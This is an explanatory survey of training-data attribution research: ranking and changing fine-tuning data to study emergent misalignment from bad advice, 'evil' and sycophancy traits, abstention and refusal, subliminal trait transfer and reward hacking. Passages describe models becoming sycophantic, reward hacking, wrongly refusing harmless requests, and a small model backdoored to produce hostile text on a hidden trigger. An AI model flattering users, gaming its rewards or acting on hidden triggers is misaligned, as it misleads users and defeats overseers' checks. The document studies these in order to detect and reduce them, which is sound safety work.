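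## Using attribution to find and change the data behind unwanted behaviour

A developer who suspects that certain training examples cause an unwanted behaviour can change those examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers have recently run such tests on several language models, and the results depended both on which examples they selected and on how they changed them.

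### Bad advice and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether all the bad examples contribute equally to it.

They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, and repeated the experiment with bad advice about cars and about education. They then asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, on topics from its political beliefs to what to do about a child who may have swallowed a battery. A second language model scored every answer from 0 to 9 for how well it matched human values, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. It rated more than 95% of the original model's answers as aligned,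 but about 45% of the answers from the model trained on career advice as misaligned.

Paulo and colleagues used the same questions to define the measured behaviour. For each question, they combined the gradients of the ten answers, weighting each by how far the answer's score lay above or below the average for that question. Anything the ten answers have in common, such as being in English, largely cancels out, which leaves the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. They ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of them and retrained the model. Each experiment used 12 runs, combining four sets of initial parameters with three data orders.

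| Career advice removed (a fifth of the data) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random examples | almost unchanged |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The ranking therefore captured something that the safety classifier, WildGuard, did not detect. But the filtered model was still badly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 40% of the time. When the data is redundant, training on the remaining four-fifths can produce much the same behaviour.

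The differences were larger when Paulo and colleagues trained on only a small part of the data. Models trained on one selected 5% of the examples gave misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, and models trained on a different 5% only 20% of the time. They also divided the ranking into tenths and trained on each tenth separately. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points below. The rates for the tenths in between roughly followed the ranking, so the scores were informative across the whole range.

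Some of this difference comes from how well the models learned the bad advice itself. Training on the least influential fifth also lowered the rate of bad answers within the narrow subject from about 95% to just under 80%.

Another experiment mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. Given one bad and one good example, WildGuard ranked the bad one as more harmful 99.98% of the time, compared with 92% for EK-FAC. The fifth of examples ranked highest by WildGuard also contained more bad advice than EK-FAC's top fifth, but removing EK-FAC's top fifth reduced misalignment slightly more.

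### Prediction and control without an explanation

Paulo and colleagues could predict which selections of data would produce more misalignment, and could raise or lower it by choosing which examples to train on. They could not work out why some examples were more influential than others. They had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were only moderate. Choosing data by these ratings also changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence. An example's length and training loss predicted very little.

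Reading the examples doesn't settle the matter either, because it isn't clear that absurd advice does more damage than merely useless advice. One of the ten most influential examples advises a user to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. But one of the ten least influential is also fairly absurd. It tells a software engineer to look for technology events in Amsterdam by visiting as many coffee shops as possible. Another of the least influential is merely useless, recommending a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience.

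The ranking of examples also differed between models. For the car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for the other two datasets it was sometimes negative. Scores from the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data using other models' scores, its misalignment rate usually changed less than when they used its own scores. They found the same for a Qwen and a Llama model.

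Influence estimates agree less between two different models than between two runs of the same model, so an example's influence probably depends on the model as well as the text. It may depend on what the model already associated with bad advice before fine-tuning. Estimation errors that differ between models could explain some of the disagreement, but the retraining results suggest that at least part of it is real.

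A developer can clean a dataset for a particular model without knowing why the ranking works. Screening new data is harder, because the developer has no rule for judging unscored examples, and a new model may need new scores. Paulo and colleagues add that their scores don't capture how examples interact, so an example that looks unimportant might matter alongside different training examples.

### Attributing a trait instead of an answer

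To trace a general trait such as malice or flattery, *Concept Influence* replaces the loss on a single answer with the activity of a direction inside the model. Each layer of a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, called activations. Earlier researchers had found directions in the space of activations that correspond to traits, including one for an "evil" persona. The method uses such a direction as follows:

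1. Choose a layer and a direction u that represents the trait.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on a reply that shows the trait, and compute a · u, where a is the layer's list of activations. The result measures how active the trait is.
3. Calculate the gradient of that number with respect to the model's parameters.
4. Put this gradient into the influence-function formula in place of the gradient of the loss on the query.

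score = ∇(a · u)ᵀ H⁻¹ g

As before, g is the training example's gradient and H is the Hessian, here approximated with EK-FAC. The score estimates how strongly the example affects the trait's activity, regardless of the words the model uses to express it.

One test query was a reply about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions traced it to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence traced it to groups about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression, which fit the trait much better.

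The researchers also tested the rankings by retraining models on filtered data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets covering political opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics, each half harmless and half harmful. They then filtered each dataset by influence on "evil" behaviour or on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, and retrained. Concept Influence generally separated harmful from harmless data more cleanly than ordinary influence functions, and removing its top-ranked examples had more predictable effects. In some cases, training on only the top 10–20% made a model more "evil" than training on everything. For insecure code, a model trained on all the data scored about 1 out of 100 for evil, while one trained on a selected subset scored around ten times that.

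Half of each dataset was harmless, so some of this success came from telling good examples from bad ones. Paulo and colleagues set a harder task in their main experiments, where every example was bad.

#### Faster versions and where they fail

Concept Influence takes about as long to run as an ordinary influence function. Replacing the Hessian and other parts of the calculation with the identity matrix gives two much faster methods. The table shows how long each method took on 1,000 examples, excluding the time to prepare the inverse Hessian.

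| Method | What it measures | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect of the example on the loss on a reply | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Effect of the example on the trait's activity | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | Trait activity in the training reply, minus that in the model's own reply to the same prompt | 142 |
| Vector filter | Trait activity in the training reply | 57 |

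The fast methods worked well when the training data resembled the unwanted behaviour, as harmful medical advice resembles malice, but became unreliable when the two were very different. With the mathematics data, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. A wrong answer to a sum doesn't seem malicious, so it may barely activate the "evil" direction, even if training on many such answers makes a model more malicious. Concept Influence was more robust to this mismatch because it estimates how training on an example would change the model, while the vector filter checks only whether the example already displays the trait.

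The vector filter, the fastest method, did best on ordinary training data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% were toxic. Training on all the conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. That is an impressive reduction in data, but the evil scores were so low that the methods had little room to differ in safety.

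All of these methods need a direction for the trait, so the auditor has to know what to look for. In a small experiment, the researchers tried to do without this knowledge. They trained a 33-million-parameter model to produce hostile text in response to a hidden trigger, and used the internal features that appeared only after this training as their directions. They then ranked the training data by these features. In the best result, nearly all the poisoned examples ranked above the clean ones (the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.946). It is unclear whether this would work for a subtler change in a much larger model.

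### Deleting, upweighting or rewriting the same examples

A developer can also rewrite an influential example so that it teaches something different. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with deleting the example or giving it more weight. The paper studies abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world.

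They scored 64,000 fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC, using 300 questions of this kind, each paired with a reply that declines to answer. They then picked the 1,600 examples predicted to encourage abstention most and the 1,600 predicted to discourage it most. They deleted each group, doubled its weight, or replaced its replies with stock sentences that declined to answer or agreed to comply. After each change, they retrained the model with the same data order. They made the same changes to random examples for comparison.

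Deleting the selected examples or giving them extra weight had weak, unstable effects, often no better than doing the same to random examples. Some effects were the opposite of those predicted, and trying other weights did not produce a consistent pattern. Rewriting the replies had much larger effects. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the selected replies were changed to abstentions.

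| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Encouraging" examples rewritten | "Discouraging" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The models also abstained more often when they should have answered. For OLMo2-7B, rewriting the discouraging examples lowered the share of abstentions that were appropriate from 77% to 68%. Still, abstention increased most for the two kinds of question used to compute the scores, and much less for questions that were subjective or lacked context.

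The toy model that learns the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 helps to explain why rewriting an example is more powerful than deleting it. Removing the 3 moves the answer only from 4 to 4.33, but changing the 3 to −10 moves it to 0.75. Rewriting can have a larger effect because it replaces the example's original contribution with a new one, while deletion only removes it.

Rewriting replies as abstentions worked at both ends of the ranking, and in OLMo2-1B it also worked when examples were ranked by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. Its success therefore doesn't confirm what the scores predicted about the original examples. Many of the selected prompts concerned unanswerable questions, so the scores seem to have located prompts whose replies matter for abstention, without reliably predicting what deleting or reweighting the existing replies would do.

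Luo and colleagues also searched directly for unanswerable questions by choosing the examples whose activations most strongly indicated one. Rewriting these examples to abstain had much less effect, probably because many of them already contained abstentions.

They repeated the experiment with the refusal of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. When they rewrote the replies as refusals in the examples predicted to encourage refusal, the model's safety score on a set of disguised harmful requests rose from 0.79 to 0.88. Rewriting random examples left it at 0.80. But the model's score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, fell from 0.52 to 0.25, a decline that testing only on harmful requests would not have shown.

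#### Why deletion worked for bad advice

Paulo and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by deleting training data, but Luo and colleagues mostly could not. One difference is that Paulo's team removed a fifth of a narrow dataset, while Luo's team removed 2.5% of a broad one, in which many other examples may encourage or discourage abstention. Paulo's team also averaged over 12 runs, which made a small effect easier to detect.

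The two studies also differ on whether a ranking carries over to other models. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their top-ranked examples and 49.5% of their bottom-ranked ones, against 2.5% expected by chance. In the three other models too, rewriting the examples ranked highest or lowest for OLMo2-1B was generally more effective than rewriting random ones. A ranking that finds prompts on a relevant subject may carry over more easily than one that sorts thousands of bad answers by how much harm they do.

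### From single documents to kinds of text

Pretraining data contain far too many documents to test one at a time, and any one document's score may be mostly error. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that influence estimates are fragile. It treats document scores as too unreliable to support claims by themselves, so it averages the scores within each kind of text.

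They took about 5.7 million documents from the training data of OLMo3-7B and sorted them by 24 topics and 24 formats into 576 bins of up to 10,000 documents each. They scored every document with TrackStar, the gradient method that Chang and colleagues used to trace facts, and averaged the scores in each bin. If the errors in 10,000 scores are independent, the error in their average is typically about a hundred times smaller than the error in a single score. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the documents in a bin share, such as a bias towards short texts.

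They did this for four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA asks about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and two parts of MMLU test knowledge of the social sciences and of science and technology. Across the 576 bins, average scores for the last three tests correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.86, but with those for SocialIQA at only 0.06 to 0.22. The bin that scored highest for SocialIQA, with literature as its topic and customer support as its format, had negative scores for the other three. Its documents are short and full of dialogue and words like "I" and "you", so they may help with social reasoning, or their gradients may simply resemble those of questions about people.

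#### Why unlearning is only a partial check

Matlin and colleagues tested the scores by unlearning, which means training a finished model further to make it forget chosen documents. Within each of the 24 topics, they compared forgetting the highest-scoring documents with forgetting random ones, using three seeds per topic. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost when it forgot the highest-scoring documents than when it forgot random ones.

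| Test | Median extra loss, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Only one of the four tests clearly showed that high-scoring documents mattered more than others. On ARC-Challenge, making the model forget high-scoring documents did slightly less damage than making it forget random ones. Matlin and colleagues therefore describe the validation as partial. They say the unlearning results support the overall pattern but do not show that individual documents are causes or explain how they affect the model.

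Making a model forget documents is also different from never training it on them, because unlearning can damage related abilities that the model learned from other data. Both sets of documents came from the same topic, so the comparison tests the ranking within topics more directly than it tests whether literature matters more than, say, software.

The team later repeated the work on two other 7-billion-parameter models with different training data. Unlearning again had selective effects, but different bins mattered, so a developer can't use the map of one model's data to choose data for another model. Making and checking the first map took about 37,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

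### A trait spread over data that look harmless

Averaging may also be useful when no single example visibly contains the problem. Developers often use distillation, which means training a student model on text generated by a teacher model. The student can pick up traits that the text doesn't seem to express. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student came to prefer owls after training on sequences of numbers from a teacher that preferred owls. They warn that misalignment can spread in the same way.

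Inspecting the data did not reveal the trait. Alex Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that generated the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones were associated with a trait. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the researchers had failed to remove some meaningful references to the traits. The researchers accepted that this was possible but maintained that the effect also occurred without such references. If Hickok is right, a better filter should find the examples responsible, but filtering by meaning cannot find them if the data contain no such references.

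Attribution scores use gradients instead of meaning, so they might detect what a reader cannot. But if a trait is spread thinly across many examples, each score reflects it only slightly. Suppose 10,000 examples from a teacher with the trait have an average score of 0.05, 10,000 from a similar teacher without it average zero, and the scores in both sets have a standard deviation of 1. The best guess from an example's score about which teacher produced it would be right only 51% of the time. If each example from the first teacher has the same small effect, removing the top-ranked tenth of those examples would help no more than removing a random tenth.

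The averages of the two sets, however, differ by 3.5 times the standard error. Attribution could therefore help a developer identify the teacher as the source, even though it could not pick out the examples responsible. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the developer has a suitable second teacher for comparison.

*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* considers why filtering supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data may not remove such inherited traits from Google's Gemini models. One hypothesis is that a model learns about the Gemini assistant during pretraining, and that fine-tuning examples identifying it as Gemini bring out the rest of that character, including traits absent from the fine-tuning data. Another is that fine-tuning favours whichever character best fits the data as a whole, and the data left after filtering still fit a character with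 the trait.

If the first hypothesis is right, the text that taught the trait is in the pretraining data, and ranking the fine-tuning data can at most find the examples that bring it out. If the second is right, almost every fine-tuning example contributes a little. Fine-tuning a model whose pretraining data never mentioned Gemini would help to tell the two apart, because under the first hypothesis the trait should not appear. Outsiders can't run this experiment on Gemini, but *Open distillation of hereditary traits* describes a way to use open models to study inherited traits, such as the high rate of negative emotion in Google's Gemma 3 27B.

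### When a model's choices determine its training data

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from ratings of its own replies. Changing one rating can change what the model tries next, and therefore what data it learns from later. This is why Rege's two measures of an effect, a replay and a rerun, can have opposite signs.

For example, suppose an assistant keeps an estimate of how well users will rate flattering replies and candid replies, starting at 6 and 5 out of 10. It always uses the style with the higher estimate, then moves that estimate halfway towards the rating it receives. It begins with flattery and gets a 2, so its estimate for flattery falls to 4. It then tries candour and happens to get a 1 from a harsh user, so its estimate for candour falls to 3 and it goes back to flattery.

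We can find the effect of the first rating by skipping its update, then either replaying the second round as recorded or letting the assistant choose again. In the last row, we assume that a second flattering reply would also have received a 2.

| Training | Flattery | Candour | Preference for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Without the first rating, second round replayed | 6 | 3 | +3 |
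| Without the first rating, assistant chooses again | 4 | 5 | −1 |

In the replay, the first rating reduced the preference for flattery by 2. In the rerun, it increased that preference by 2, because the low rating led the assistant to give the harsh user a candid reply. Both calculations are exact. The replay is right for a developer who will retrain on a fixed record of old conversations, and the rerun is right for one who will repeat the whole process.

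A first-order estimate that follows the recorded run gives the same answer as the replay. If the first rating has slightly less weight, the estimate for flattery ends slightly above 4, and the assistant still chooses candour in the second round. The choice changes only when the weight falls below half. Real language models generate their replies partly at random, so a small change in weight slightly alters the chance of each reply, but a derivative that treats the recorded replies as fixed leaves out this effect.

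The rerun also needs a rating that isn't in the record, because nobody rated the flattering reply that the assistant never gave in the second round. An automatic grader can supply the missing rating, but the original user usually can't. Chance also affects which replies a model tries, so a developer would need many reruns to estimate the average effect.

A single conversation may also be the wrong thing to score. If a grader gives flattery high marks everywhere, removing one conversation will change very little, because the model will soon earn the same reward in another. It is more useful to change the grader and run the training again. This matters for emergent misalignment, which, as Paulo and colleagues note, can also follow from training on episodes of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. Paulo and colleagues could remove a fifth of the bad advice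 and leave the rest unchanged. But if a developer removed a fifth of the reward-hacking episodes during reinforcement learning, the model would then generate different episodes, some of which could also be reward hacking.
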